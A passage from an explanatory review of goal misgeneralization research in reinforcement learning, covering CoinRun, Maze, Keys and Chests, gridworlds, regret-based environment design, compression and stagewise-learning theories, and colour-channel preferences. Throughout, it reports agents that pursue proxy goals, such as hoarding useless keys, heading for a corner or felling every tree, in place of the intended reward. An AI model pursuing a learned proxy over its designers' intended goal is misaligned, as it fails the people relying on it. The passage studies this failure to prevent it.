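The mouse also sees the whole maze, while the CoinRun agent sees only its surroundings. Cheese in the lower right therefore makes an image unlike any in training, and a rule that worked near the corner may not apply. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found something similar in their own mazes. They put the cheese in the corner in most training levels and in a region around the corner in the rest. Agents given ordinary training scored low on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, however large that region was.

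How often a feature varies is therefore a poor measure of training diversity. It matters more whether the variation reduces the reward for following the proxy, and whether an agent that handles the variation has learned something that also works in the new levels.

### When the proxy is a means to the goal

In CoinRun and Maze, the proxy is a place where the reward happens to be, whereas in Keys and Chests it is a means of earning the reward, because the agent needs a key to open a chest.

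The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so there was a chest for every key. The maze and the positions of the keys and chests varied between levels, but this variety could not teach the agent that a key might be worthless. For that, it needed levels with more keys than chests, which it encountered only in the test. There it routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it had already collected, which the game displays at the top of the screen.

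Koch and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. A reader of jbkjr and Langosco's post suggested instead that the agent collects all the keys and then opens all the chests. Both descriptions fit the agent's detours for surplus keys, and either goal would have done well in training. The agent's return was also much lower in the test than in training, but this is weaker evidence than the detours because the number of chests it could open may have differed between training and test levels.

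In this example, a designer could easily vary the wrong thing. The lesson from CoinRun might be to randomise the positions of objects, but Keys and Chests already does so. The ratio of keys to chests separates the goals, and it matters only because of how keys and chests interact.

Adding some levels with many keys might not be enough to separate the goal from the proxy, because a detour to a useless key only delays the agent. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, taking 50 extra steps before opening a chest reduces the value of that reward by about 5 percent, whereas running past the coin in CoinRun loses the whole reward.

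### What an agent never experiences

An agent can also miss the relevant variety because its episodes are too short. Shah and colleagues show this in Monster Gridworld, a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase the agent. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when a monster catches it unshielded. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples afterwards.

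The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200 steps. For each training length, they trained 10 agents, set aside the best and the worst, and tested the other eight for 100 episodes each. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so agents trained on the shortest episodes had little experience of a grid without them. In the test, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, even though this meant collecting fewer apples. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. After the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

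The agents trained on short episodes did not ignore apples completely. Their behavior fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only while monsters remained. Shah and colleagues point out that the training reward already distinguished these goals, since apples earned points and picking up a shield never did. But an agent that overvalued shields still did well in 25 steps, so training did little to correct it. As in Keys and Chests, the agents kept pursuing something that had helped them earn reward after it stopped being useful.

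Tree Gridworld has no separate test. An agent earns a point for each tree it chops down in a 10-by-10 grid, and the game never resets. New trees grow more slowly when few are left. With n trees standing, out of a maximum of 10, the probability that a new one appears at each step is

max( 0.000001, 0.3 · ln(1 + n) / ln(11) ).

This is 30 percent with 10 trees and about 9 percent with one. With no trees, the agent has to wait a million steps on average for a new one. The agent therefore earns the most by leaving enough trees standing for new ones to grow quickly.

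At first the agent chops so badly that there are nearly always about 10 trees. Any improvement in chopping earns it more reward, so its experience fits both the goal "chop sustainably" and the goal "chop as fast as possible". Once it chops well, it fells every tree in most copies of the game and earns almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learns to spare the last few trees, and later it usually keeps between six and nine standing. It can recover partly because it learns from 256 copies of the game at once, so even when all of them are bare, a tree appears in one of them about every 4,000 steps. When the researchers set the minimum growth rate to zero, the agent destroyed all the trees and never recovered.

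Here the agent's own skill creates the situation that separates the goals. A designer could not have supplied the missing variety simply by generating more starting grids, because trees become scarce mainly when the agent chops them well. This matters when comparing network sizes, because a larger network that learns faster would reach the bare grid sooner, with less experience of the game.

Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization, so the examples reveal little about how likely it is. The gridworlds show how limited experience can produce a wrong goal, but not how often it does.

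### When a more complex feature pays for itself

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of how much data a network needs before it stops relying on a shortcut. They treat learning as compression. Suppose we want to send someone the labels for a set of images they already have. We could send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by whatever corrections the rule needs. A complex rule takes longer to describe than a simple one but may need fewer corrections.

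Leaving out the part of the cost that is the same for every rule, the expected length of the message in bits is

L(p) + N · D(p).

L(p) is the length of the rule p, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example that p requires because its predictions are imperfect. The first term is a fixed cost, while the second grows with the amount of data. A learner that minimises the total will switch from a shortcut to a more complex feature when the savings on corrections exceed the cost of the longer rule, which happens at

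N = (L_feature − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_feature).

Suppose the true feature predicts every label correctly but takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut. The shortcut mislabels some examples, and the learner is given its error rate.

| Share of examples where the shortcut fails | Extra bits per example | Examples needed before the true feature pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0 | No number is enough |
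| 2 percent | 0.14 | About 7,100 |
| 11 percent | 0.50 | About 2,000 |

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits. A network had to judge whether a digit was below or above 5. The digit's shape was the true feature, and its colour was a shortcut that often matched the answer. To find out which one a network relied on, they shuffled each feature among the test images and measured how much accuracy fell. As training data grew, networks switched from relying on colour to relying on shape. They switched with less data when colour was less reliable, as the formula predicts.

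More data could also lead a network away from the true feature. In another version, each image carried a small watermark that predicted the label better than the digit did, but only in the training environments. To use the watermark, a network had to memorise many patterns. Networks relied on the digit's shape when they had a moderate amount of data and switched to the watermark when they had more. The switch took more data when there were more patterns to memorise. Across all the settings, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976, but the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

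The account fits the CoinRun sweep best. When the coin is always at the end, the proxy never fails, so learning about the coin brings no benefit, however many levels there are. This matches the failure of agents trained on 100,000 levels and on 100 million. Once a few levels place the coin randomly, learning about it helps, and the benefit grows with the share of such levels. Shah and colleagues' replication fits for the same reason, and so does Monster Gridworld, where longer episodes contain more situations in which overvaluing shields reduces reward.

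The theory fits the Maze sweep less well. It makes sense that the agent keeps using location while location is a good guide, because a better rule would help only a little. But as the region grows and location becomes less informative, the agent should rely on it less, and Mini and colleagues' coefficients show no clear fall. The maze agent also combines location with the sight of the cheese, whereas the theory compares rules that each use a separate feature. Marty and colleagues list this as a limitation. The theory makes no clear prediction for Keys and Chests, because collecting a key is never a mistake in the training levels.

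These sweeps also test the theory incompletely, because they varied how often or how badly the proxy failed, while the theory's central claim is about the amount of data. Testing that claim would mean keeping the share of random coins fixed, say at 2 percent, and varying the number of levels. In reinforcement learning, it isn't obvious whether N should be the number of levels, episodes or steps. The agent also has no labels to predict, and its own behaviour determines what data it receives.

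The theory suggests how network size could affect the outcome. Marty and colleagues estimate the length of a rule from how quickly a network learns it. They train the network on growing amounts of data and add up the extra errors it makes before its performance settles. A feature that takes few examples to learn therefore counts as simple, and the same feature can be simple for one network and complex for another. If a larger network learned to recognise and reach coins from fewer examples, the intended goal would count as simpler for that network. Koch and colleagues suggested that a large model may be less prone to the failure when the true reward is hard to predict, because it can model that reward better.

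But a larger network might also learn the proxy faster, and only the difference in how hard the goal and the proxy are to learn matters. Marty and colleagues varied the data, not the network size, so their experiments don't show whether a larger network would increase or decrease that difference. With no random coins, the change wouldn't matter, because the formula then gives no switching point for a network of any size.

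### Using levels without rewards

Adding varied levels to training works only if the designer knows what to vary. Shah and colleagues call knowing this a core difficulty, because a new situation may change something that stayed fixed in training and that nobody thought of as a feature. They note that even in image classification, researchers often fail to include the relevant variety.

*CoinRun* describes an attempt to get around this by letting the agent look at the new levels before it acts in them. The company Aligned AI and its collaborators built an agent called ACE, short for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation". ACE first trained on ordinary CoinRun levels, with the coin at the right and the usual reward. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins and no reward, moving mainly to the right, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each.

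The algorithm compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. The agent could then show a person a typical high-scoring image for each candidate, and the person would choose the correct one. After this single choice, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with random coins, using its own estimate of the reward. A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and maximised the average of the two candidates.

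The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 other levels with random coins.

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random mixture of rightward moves | 55.50 percent |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13 percent |
| Prudent ACE, with no human choice | 65.42 percent |
| ACE, with one human choice | 71.70 percent |

ACE beat the rightward baseline by 16.2 percentage points, while the standard agent beat it by 3.6. In one level, ACE jumped back for a coin it had passed, but the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

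Coins and right-hand walls occur apart in the unrewarded levels, as they did not in training. This is enough to distinguish two explanations of the original reward, reaching the coin and reaching the wall, but not to determine which is correct. Either a human had to choose between them or the agent had to compromise. The prudent agent, which compromises, can do fairly well in CoinRun because it can get the coin on the way to the end. An average of the two goals might be much less useful in a game where pursuing one ruled out the other.

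The result is hard to evaluate because the algorithm is proprietary. The paper does not disclose how the algorithm generates the two candidates, so other researchers cannot tell whether it would find the right pair in a game where the relevant feature is less visible than a coin. ACE still failed to get the coin in 28 percent of levels. It is unclear how much of this was due to its goal and how much to the difficulty of the levels without the score of an agent trained on randomly placed coins with the true reward. ACE also practiced for 100,000 steps on the new kind of level, which the standard agent did not. Giving the standard agent the same practice, with the reward for reaching the right-hand end, would show how much of the improvement came from the change of goal.

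## How strongly training selects against the proxy

When distinguishing levels are rare, an agent that always follows the proxy earns almost as much as one that follows the intended goal, and training may stop before it separates the two. Moving the coin in 2 percent of levels made a large difference in CoinRun, but this figure does not apply generally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out how the required share of distinguishing levels depends on how close training comes to the best possible policy. They also studied training that favors levels where the agent does badly.

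### When following the proxy is good enough

They call a level distinguishing if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly there and still fall short of the best possible return by more than some amount C. A level is non-distinguishing if every perfect way of pursuing the proxy also earns the best possible return. A maze with the cheese in its usual corner is non-distinguishing. So is a maze where walls seal off the cheese, because every policy earns zero return there, including those that pursue the proxy.

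Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and suppose returns lie between 0 and 1. Training rarely finds the best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume it may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Now take a policy that pursues the proxy in every level.

1. On the non-distinguishing levels, a share of 1 − α, it earns the best possible return, by definition.
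2. On the distinguishing levels, a share of α, it loses at most 1, because returns lie between 0 and 1.
3. Its average loss in training is therefore at most (1 − α) · 0 + α · 1, which is α.
4. If α is no larger than ε, this loss is within the tolerance, and training may stop at this policy.

After training, the agent may meet many more distinguishing levels. If they make up a share β of levels, the policy can lose more than C on each, so its average return can fall short of the best by more than β · C.

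The theorem shows only that training can end with a proxy-seeking policy. A policy that seeks the cheese is also within the tolerance, and the theorem doesn't account for the inductive biases that would favour one or the other. A large enough share α of distinguishing levels rules out the proxy-seeking policy in the proof. That policy loses more than C on each of these levels, so its average loss in training is more than α · C, and training can't end with it once α · C reaches the tolerance ε.

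### Judging a policy by its worst levels

Regret is how far a policy's expected return falls short of the best possible policy's. Ordinary training minimises average regret on a fixed mix of levels, which amounts to maximising average return. Minimax regret training instead minimises regret on whichever mix of levels is worst for the policy, as if an adversary looked at the current policy and chose the levels where its regret is highest.

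A policy that sees the whole level can, in principle, act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training comes within ε of that minimum, the policy's regret is at most ε on every mix of levels, including the mix that the agent meets after training.

This argument doesn't involve α or require the designer to know what the proxy is. Conversely, any policy with regret of at most ε on every possible mix must be within ε of the minimax optimum. If the adversary finds only levels whose regret is within η of the worst, the guarantee weakens to ε + η.

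In a made-up example, suppose the best policy earns 0.9 in every maze, 1 percent of the training mazes are distinguishing, and ε is 0.02. One agent always goes to the corner and earns nothing when the cheese is elsewhere. Another always goes to the cheese but takes a slightly roundabout route, so it earns 0.02 less than the best policy in every maze.

| | Corner-seeker | Roundabout cheese-seeker |
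|---|---|---|
| Average regret on the training mix | 0.009 | 0.02 |
| Regret on the worst levels | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Regret when every new level is distinguishing | 0.9 | 0.02 |

Both agents are within the tolerance of ordinary training, and the corner-seeker scores higher. The cheese-seeker would score higher only if more than 2.2 percent of the mazes were distinguishing mazes. Under minimax regret, only the cheese-seeker is acceptable.

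The guarantee assumes that the adversary can produce distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them. The second assumption may fail in practice, because a designer who never thought of a situation may not have specified the right reward for it.

Whether the adversary looks for high regret or low return also matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents against an adversary that minimised return. In most of these runs, about 80 percent of the mazes it collected were impossible, with no path to the cheese, compared with about 18 percent of the generator's usual mazes with cheese in the corner. An impossible maze has zero return but also zero regret, since no policy could do better. The agents got little reward to learn from and did badly even on ordinary levels.

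### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training in mazes of 13 by 13 squares, based on the games of Langosco and colleagues. Each square has a 25 percent chance of being a wall. The agent receives a stack of grids that mark the positions of the walls, the mouse and each kind of object, instead of a picture.

- In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse earns a point for reaching the cheese. The cheese is in the top left corner in non-distinguishing levels and can be anywhere in the others.
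- In Cheese on a Dish, the mouse earns a point for the cheese and nothing for the dish. They share a square in non-distinguishing levels and have separate random positions in the others. Reaching either one ends the episode, so a mouse that heads for the dish loses its chance of the cheese.
- In Keys and Chests, non-distinguishing levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

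The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in 10. They trained agents for 200 million steps in the two cheese games and 400 million in Keys and Chests, then tested them on distinguishing levels.

The standard method was domain randomization, which draws new levels from the same fixed mix throughout training. The regret-based methods are types of unsupervised environment design, which *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes as a game between a teacher that proposes levels and a student that trains on them. Both regret-based methods in this experiment keep a store of 4,096 levels and prioritize those with the highest estimated regret.

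Prioritized level replay (PLR) alternates between two kinds of round. In one, it draws new levels from the fixed mix, lets the agent play them without learning, and stores those with high regret. In the other, it trains the agent on stored levels. PLR can therefore repeat useful levels but not create similar ones. The second method, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of levels the agent has just trained on, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

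With domain randomization, agents followed the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10 percent of training in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1 percent in Cheese on a Dish. Below those shares, they still did well on non-distinguishing levels. On distinguishing levels, they scored highly on the proxy by reaching the corner, collecting the dish or carrying surplus keys. Their low returns on these levels were therefore mainly due to pursuing the wrong goal rather than lacking skill.

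The regret-based methods generally needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them avoided the failure when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact knowledge of each level's best possible return did best, and was robust in all three games at every share tested above zero. By a rough count from the published settings, a run in one of the cheese games draws about 1.6 million new levels, so at the lowest share only about 16 would be distinguishing. ACCEL can store those few and fill its collection with variations on them.

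Measurements of the levels used in training support this explanation. The regret-based methods trained on a larger share of distinguishing levels than the generator supplied, with one exception in Keys and Chests. The share they used fell as the supply shrank, and each method failed below a certain point. When the generator supplied no distinguishing levels, neither PLR nor standard ACCEL could help. A version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese freely succeeded even then, but it had another source of distinguishing levels.

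The change from one goal to the other could be partial. The researchers tested one agent from each training setup with the cheese in 122 positions, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed. Agents trained with more distinguishing levels, or with a more advanced method, succeeded in more positions, but some still failed in certain positions. An agent can therefore have a high average return and still fail to get the cheese in a small set of levels.

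### When the regret estimate is wrong

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return for each level. The researchers could find it in these small games. In Keys and Chests, their program compares 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests for every level. Finding the best possible return is rarely possible in a larger game, so they also tested an estimate of regret, which subtracts the current policy's average return from the highest return any agent has achieved on that level during the run.

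This estimate failed in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL performed worse than domain randomization when it used the estimate and did not increase the share of distinguishing levels. A level with only three chests gives an agent few chances to earn a high return by luck, so the best return on record may be far below the highest possible return.

Suppose the best policy could earn 2.8 on a level with many surplus keys. The agent collects all the keys first and earns about 2.0 each time, and its best return is 2.1. Its true regret is 0.8, but the estimate is only 0.1 because the agent makes the same mistake on every attempt. On another level with ten chests, lucky variation between attempts might produce an estimate of 0.5, so the algorithm would choose that level instead.

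ACCEL made this worse by copying the levels that the faulty regret estimate ranked highly. PLR was less affected. ACCEL succeeded in the same game when it used exact regret, so the failure came from the estimate rather than the objective.

Later work has not solved this problem. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls misestimated regret a fundamental challenge for these methods. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) explains that common estimates tend to favour levels with a high success rate. They correctly give low scores to impossible levels, but they also give low scores to possible levels that the agent almost never solves. *PACE* (2026) argues that estimates that rely on the critic inherit its errors, and instead scores levels by how much training on them would change the network's parameters.

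The bias is a particular problem for goal misgeneralization because an agent with a well-established proxy may fail the same way every time. The levels that would correct it can then look like levels where it has nothing left to learn.

### Training for longer

More training should bring the policy closer to the best possible return, which reduces ε, so a smaller share of distinguishing levels should be enough to select against the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked this in Cheese on a Dish by extending domain randomization from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. When 0.1 percent of levels were distinguishing, agents gradually stopped following the proxy after the first 200 million steps.

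The lower the share, the less the extra training helped. Even after 1.5 billion steps, domain randomization was less robust than most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million. The regret-based methods take about twice as long for the same number of training steps, because the agent also has to play levels so that the algorithm can score them, but this doesn't explain the difference, since domain randomization had seven and a half times as many steps. The extended runs used only three random starting points per setup, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

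The share of distinguishing levels needed also depends on how noticeable the proxy is. In the main version of Cheese on a Dish, the researchers gave the agent six identical grids marking the dish and only one marking the cheese, to encourage the network to rely on the dish. With a single grid for each, all the methods were fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were very rare. Adding more copies of the dish grid made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

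The copies only made the dish easier for the network to use. They gave the agent no new information and did not change the reward for any action. The 1 percent threshold in this game therefore measures the pressure needed to overcome this particular bias toward the dish.

### How the goal changes during training

An agent may follow a proxy for a while even when distinguishing levels are common. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simplified Cheese in the Corner, an open 11 by 11 grid with the inner walls removed. The cheese was at a random position in 40 to 70 percent of the training levels, depending on the run, and in the top left corner in the rest. There are only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so the researchers could calculate regret exactly instead of estimating it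 from play.

Most of the agents they studied in detail went through three phases.

1. The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it and the cheese are. This eventually takes it to the corner, though it wastes moves by bumping into the edges.
2. The mouse takes a shortest path to the corner and passes through the cheese if it lies on such a path. It never moves right or down to reach the cheese.
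3. The mouse goes straight to the cheese, wherever it is.

Regret stayed nearly constant within a phase and fell quickly between phases. The researchers detected all three phases in 23 of 25 runs in the setting they studied most closely, where 60 percent of levels had randomly placed cheese and the discount factor was 0.98.

In the second phase, the proxy persists despite frequent failure. When the mouse and cheese are both placed at random, a path up and to the left can reach the cheese in about 29 percent of cases. A second-phase agent therefore misses the cheese in more than 40 percent of its training episodes, but its behaviour stays much the same for a long time. In the run that Elliott and colleagues illustrate, stopping after 2,000 updates would have left an agent that heads for the corner. The agent later learned the intended goal without any change to the training.

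Those 2,000 updates used about 1.2 billion steps of play. The agents in the original Cheese in the Corner used a sixth as many steps, yet learned the intended goal when only 10 percent of their levels were distinguishing levels. The training method probably explains the difference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used PPO, which reuses each batch of experience, and their settings imply about 122,000 updates in 200 million steps. Elliott and colleagues used a simpler method, REINFORCE, without a critic, and made one update for every 614,400 steps. The amount of experience is therefore a poor measure of selection pressure by itself, because the pressure also depends on how much the network changes in response.

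The discount factor also affected whether and when agents entered the second phase. With a value close to 1, the first phase's wasted moves barely reduce the discounted reward. The researchers fitted a formula for the start of the second phase. With randomly placed cheese in half of the levels, it gives about 670 updates for a discount factor of 0.97 and about 1,670 for 0.99. When the factor was 0.99 and at least 60 percent of levels had randomly placed cheese, agents went directly from the first phase to the third, without adopting the second phase's proxy.

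### Regret against complexity

Elliott and colleagues explain the phases as a trade-off between regret and complexity. They measure complexity by the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how precisely a network's parameters must be set for a policy to work. Some parameter settings near a trained network have regret within a small amount t of the network's own. As t shrinks, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly in proportion to t raised to the power λ. Halving t divides the volume by about 1,000 if λ is 10, and by about a billion if λ is 30. A simple policy has a low λ because many slightly different networks carry it out almost equally well.

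The researchers estimated λ by repeatedly disturbing the parameters of a trained network and measuring how much its regret rose. Across the 25 runs, the average estimate was about 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. The estimate rose sharply when regret fell, and both changed in steps.

The theory concerns an idealised learner that doesn't adjust one network step by step. Instead, it keeps a probability for every possible setting of the parameters and revises these probabilities as it sees more episodes. After n episodes, the region around a solution with regret G has a score of approximately

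n · G + λ · ln n,

and the learner favours the region with the lower score. The first term grows in proportion to experience, while the second grows much more slowly. Simplicity therefore matters most early on, and regret decides the outcome in the end. Between two solutions with the same regret, the learner favours the simpler one, a principle that Wang and Murfet's *Patterning* (2026) calls internal model selection.

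Suppose a proxy-seeking policy has a regret of 0.05 and a λ of 10, and a policy with the intended goal has no regret but a λ of 30. The first policy could have this regret if it received no reward in 5 percent of levels and full reward in the rest.

| Episodes (n) | Score of the proxy | Score of the intended goal | Favoured policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51 | 138 | Proxy |
| 1,000 | 119 | 207 | Proxy |
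| 3,200 | 241 | 242 | Nearly equal |
| 10,000 | 592 | 276 | Intended goal |

The preference switches when n / ln n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in regret. Here that ratio is 20 / 0.05 = 400, so n is about 3,230. The switch is abrupt because the learner's probabilities depend exponentially on the scores. A hundred episodes after the two policies are equally probable, the one with the intended goal is about 80 times as probable as the one with the proxy.

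In the example, the switch also comes later when distinguishing levels are rarer. If they were a tenth as common, the proxy's regret would be 0.005, and the switch would come after about 42,600 episodes, 13 times as long. With no distinguishing levels, the switch would never come, as in the compression theory of Marty and colleagues. In that theory, the penalty for a complex rule is fixed, but in this example it keeps growing slowly with experience.

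The experiment fits this account but doesn't establish that the agents learned the proxy first because of its low complexity. Any process that learns easy behaviour before difficult behaviour could produce the same two staircases. Elliott and colleagues did rule out one trivial explanation, that λ is only regret measured on another scale. If it were, λ would have risen by the same amount per unit of regret at both transitions, and it did not.

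They also estimated λ using only levels with the cheese in the corner, where the second and third phases both have zero regret. The estimates often showed a spike or a change of slope at the transition between these phases. This suggests that a change of goal might be detectable even on levels where it doesn't show in behaviour or reward. But these estimates varied a lot within and between runs, so they are not yet a reliable test.

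The largest gap is between the idealised learner and real training. Ordinary training adjusts a single network in small steps, and nobody has worked out how its results relate to the learner's probabilities, so the number of episodes at which a real agent would switch can't be calculated from the formula. The proof also requires that no episode can earn more than the best expected return from its starting point, which holds in this grid but can fail in games that involve chance. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that goal misgeneralization is "arguably" an example of what they describe.

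### Where network size could matter

Neither group compared networks of different sizes, so the following is inferred from their theories. Elliott and colleagues' network has about 197,000 parameters, going by its layer sizes, far fewer than the Maze agent. In a standard statistical model where every parameter has its own separate effect, λ is half the number of parameters, which would be nearly 100,000 here. The network's average λ in the final phase was only 329. These estimates are approximate, but they suggest that the intended goal uses only a small part of what the network could represent. A shortage of parameters is therefore unlikely to explain the time the network spent in the second phase.

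Network size could still change ε. Wider networks learned faster in Cobbe and colleagues' experiments, so after the same amount of training a larger network might be closer to the best possible return. In the earlier example, where following the proxy loses 0.9 of return in each distinguishing maze, cutting ε from 0.02 to 0.005 would reduce the share of distinguishing mazes needed to rule out the corner-seeker from 2.2 percent to about 0.6 percent. Larger networks would then be less prone to goal misgeneralization when distinguishing levels are rare but present.

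A second possibility is that a small network can't reach a policy that handles every level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended their theorem to agents that can't see everything relevant about a level, and so can't follow every policy. If two levels look identical but require different actions, no policy can be perfect in both, so some regret always remains. The extended theorem covers any restricted set of policies, so it should also apply to a network too small to handle all the levels at once, though the researchers did not use it that way.

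This restriction weakens the guarantee for minimax regret. Suppose a small network can't get its regret below 0.3 on some very winding mazes. Minimax training then doesn't favor a policy with zero regret on the other mazes over one with a regret of 0.3 there. If ignoring the cheese gives a regret of 0.9, the second policy could go to the corner in a third of the mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) identifies the corresponding problem in training. Once the agent reaches the lowest possible worst-case regret, the adversary keeps choosing levels where the agent can't improve further, and learning stagnates. A larger network that could handle the winding mazes would remove this obstacle. An objective that goes on to reduce regret on other levels once worst-case regret is as low as possible might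 also remove it, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend this kind of refinement.

Finally, network size could change how complex each goal is. If a larger network halved the difference in λ in the invented example, from 20 to 10, the switch to the intended goal would come after about 1,460 episodes instead of 3,230. If a larger network made the proxy simpler and left the intended goal unchanged, the switch would come later. Elliott and colleagues measured only one architecture, so their results don't show which is more likely.

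Researchers could test these possibilities by repeating Abdel Sadek and colleagues' sweep with several network widths and recording the smallest share of distinguishing levels that produces the intended goal at each width. Comparing the networks both at equal return and after equal training would help distinguish faster learning from a change in how easily the network learns one goal relative to the other.

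## How chance and earlier training change the goal

Langosco and colleagues trained a Maze agent to find a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. They left out trials where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. They found the same preference when they retrained the agent from other random seeds. A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, which here include the network's initial parameters and its training levels.

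*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), a follow-up that built on the original code and used far more agents, found that the preference depends partly on the seed. It also identified a problem with the test: the game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the line about half the time and the gem only about 20 percent of the time. The agent may often have chosen the gem because it couldn't see the line.

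### Which colour channel the agent uses

To remove this problem, they built a simpler game. The maze was always 5 by 5 squares with no dead ends, so the mouse could always reach one object without crossing the other. Both objects were large enough to see and had pure colours. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with 40 hours for the original game, so they could train over 1,000 agents.

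In each main experiment, the researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, then tested them all on the same 1,000 new levels. They measured competence by the number of steps an agent took to reach an object. Trained agents averaged 4 steps, while random movement averaged 96. They measured preference by how often an agent reached one object before the other. An agent heading for one object accidentally steps on the other first about 20 percent of the time, so a score of 80 percent counts as a full preference.

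Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, and several had no preference. But when the researchers offered the same agents a green line instead, many chose the line, while others still chose the gem. The agents remained competent in most cases, so the seed alone had changed which object they pursued.

The likely reason is that the network receives an image as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue, and a yellow object shows up in both the red and the green channel. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either one, and training favours neither. Against a black background, the channel it uses determines what it can detect in the test.

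| Channel the agent uses | Red line | Green line | Yellow gem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Visible | Invisible | Visible |
| Green | Invisible | Visible | Visible |

An agent that relies on the green channel can see a yellow gem but not a red line, so offering it the two doesn't test whether it prefers colour or shape. If we offer it a green line instead of the red one, it sees both objects and may well choose the line for its shape. The same agent can therefore seem to prefer colour in one test and shape in the other.

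Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this explanation by training 100 more agents on black backgrounds, because the game's usual background textures contain unequal amounts of red, green and blue, which could favour one channel. On black, the results for red and green lines became much more alike. The agents divided roughly evenly when choosing between a red line and a green line, though many had no strong preference. Their choice between the two lines accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

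The channel therefore explains much of the behavior, but not all of it. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had also learned something about shape. The researchers also trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background, which is visible only in the red channel. They expected these agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem, since yellow and red lines look the same in that channel. About half chose the gem, and this result remains unexplained.

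### One agent in 500

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line on a black background. White appears in all three colour channels, so agents can learn the task in more ways. They tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels for each pair, and searched the results for rarer behaviour.

Of the 512 agents, only Agent-439, named after its seed, was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another agent did worse than random movement when both objects were lines visible in only one channel. Two more seemed to ignore the blue channel, since they did not prefer the original white line to a yellow one.

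Agent-439's preference held over 1,000 levels, so it is not a fluke of testing. The rate of such agents is much less certain. With one case in 512, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000. The researchers also looked for many kinds of oddities, so they were likely to find some. But if the rate is about 1 in 500, someone who trains ten agents has only a 2 percent chance of getting one.

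### What agents keep from earlier training

An agent that has already trained on another task starts with learned parameters instead of random ones. Brown and Young studied how this affects the goals it learns next. Their agents moved through 8 by 8 mazes, earning 1 point for reaching a goal object and losing 0.1 for every other step. The object was black, red or blue, and its shape was a cross, a plus, a diamond or a ring, which gives 12 possible goals.

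The researchers trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then copied each agent eight times and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different one of the eight red or black goals. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. They trained other agents in a maze with a second object that earned no reward, which brought the total to 298.

For the tests, Brown and Young added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. This made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 mazes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if either.

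They summarised the choices with Elo scores. Each agent gives every object a score V, and the probability that it chooses object A over object B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

An object that scores 200 points more than another should therefore win about 76 percent of the time. The scores can fit well only if the agent's choices are consistent. If it usually chose A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores could match all three. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, they correctly predicted the more popular object 89.7 percent of the time. The agents ranked objects fairly consistently even though training never required them to.

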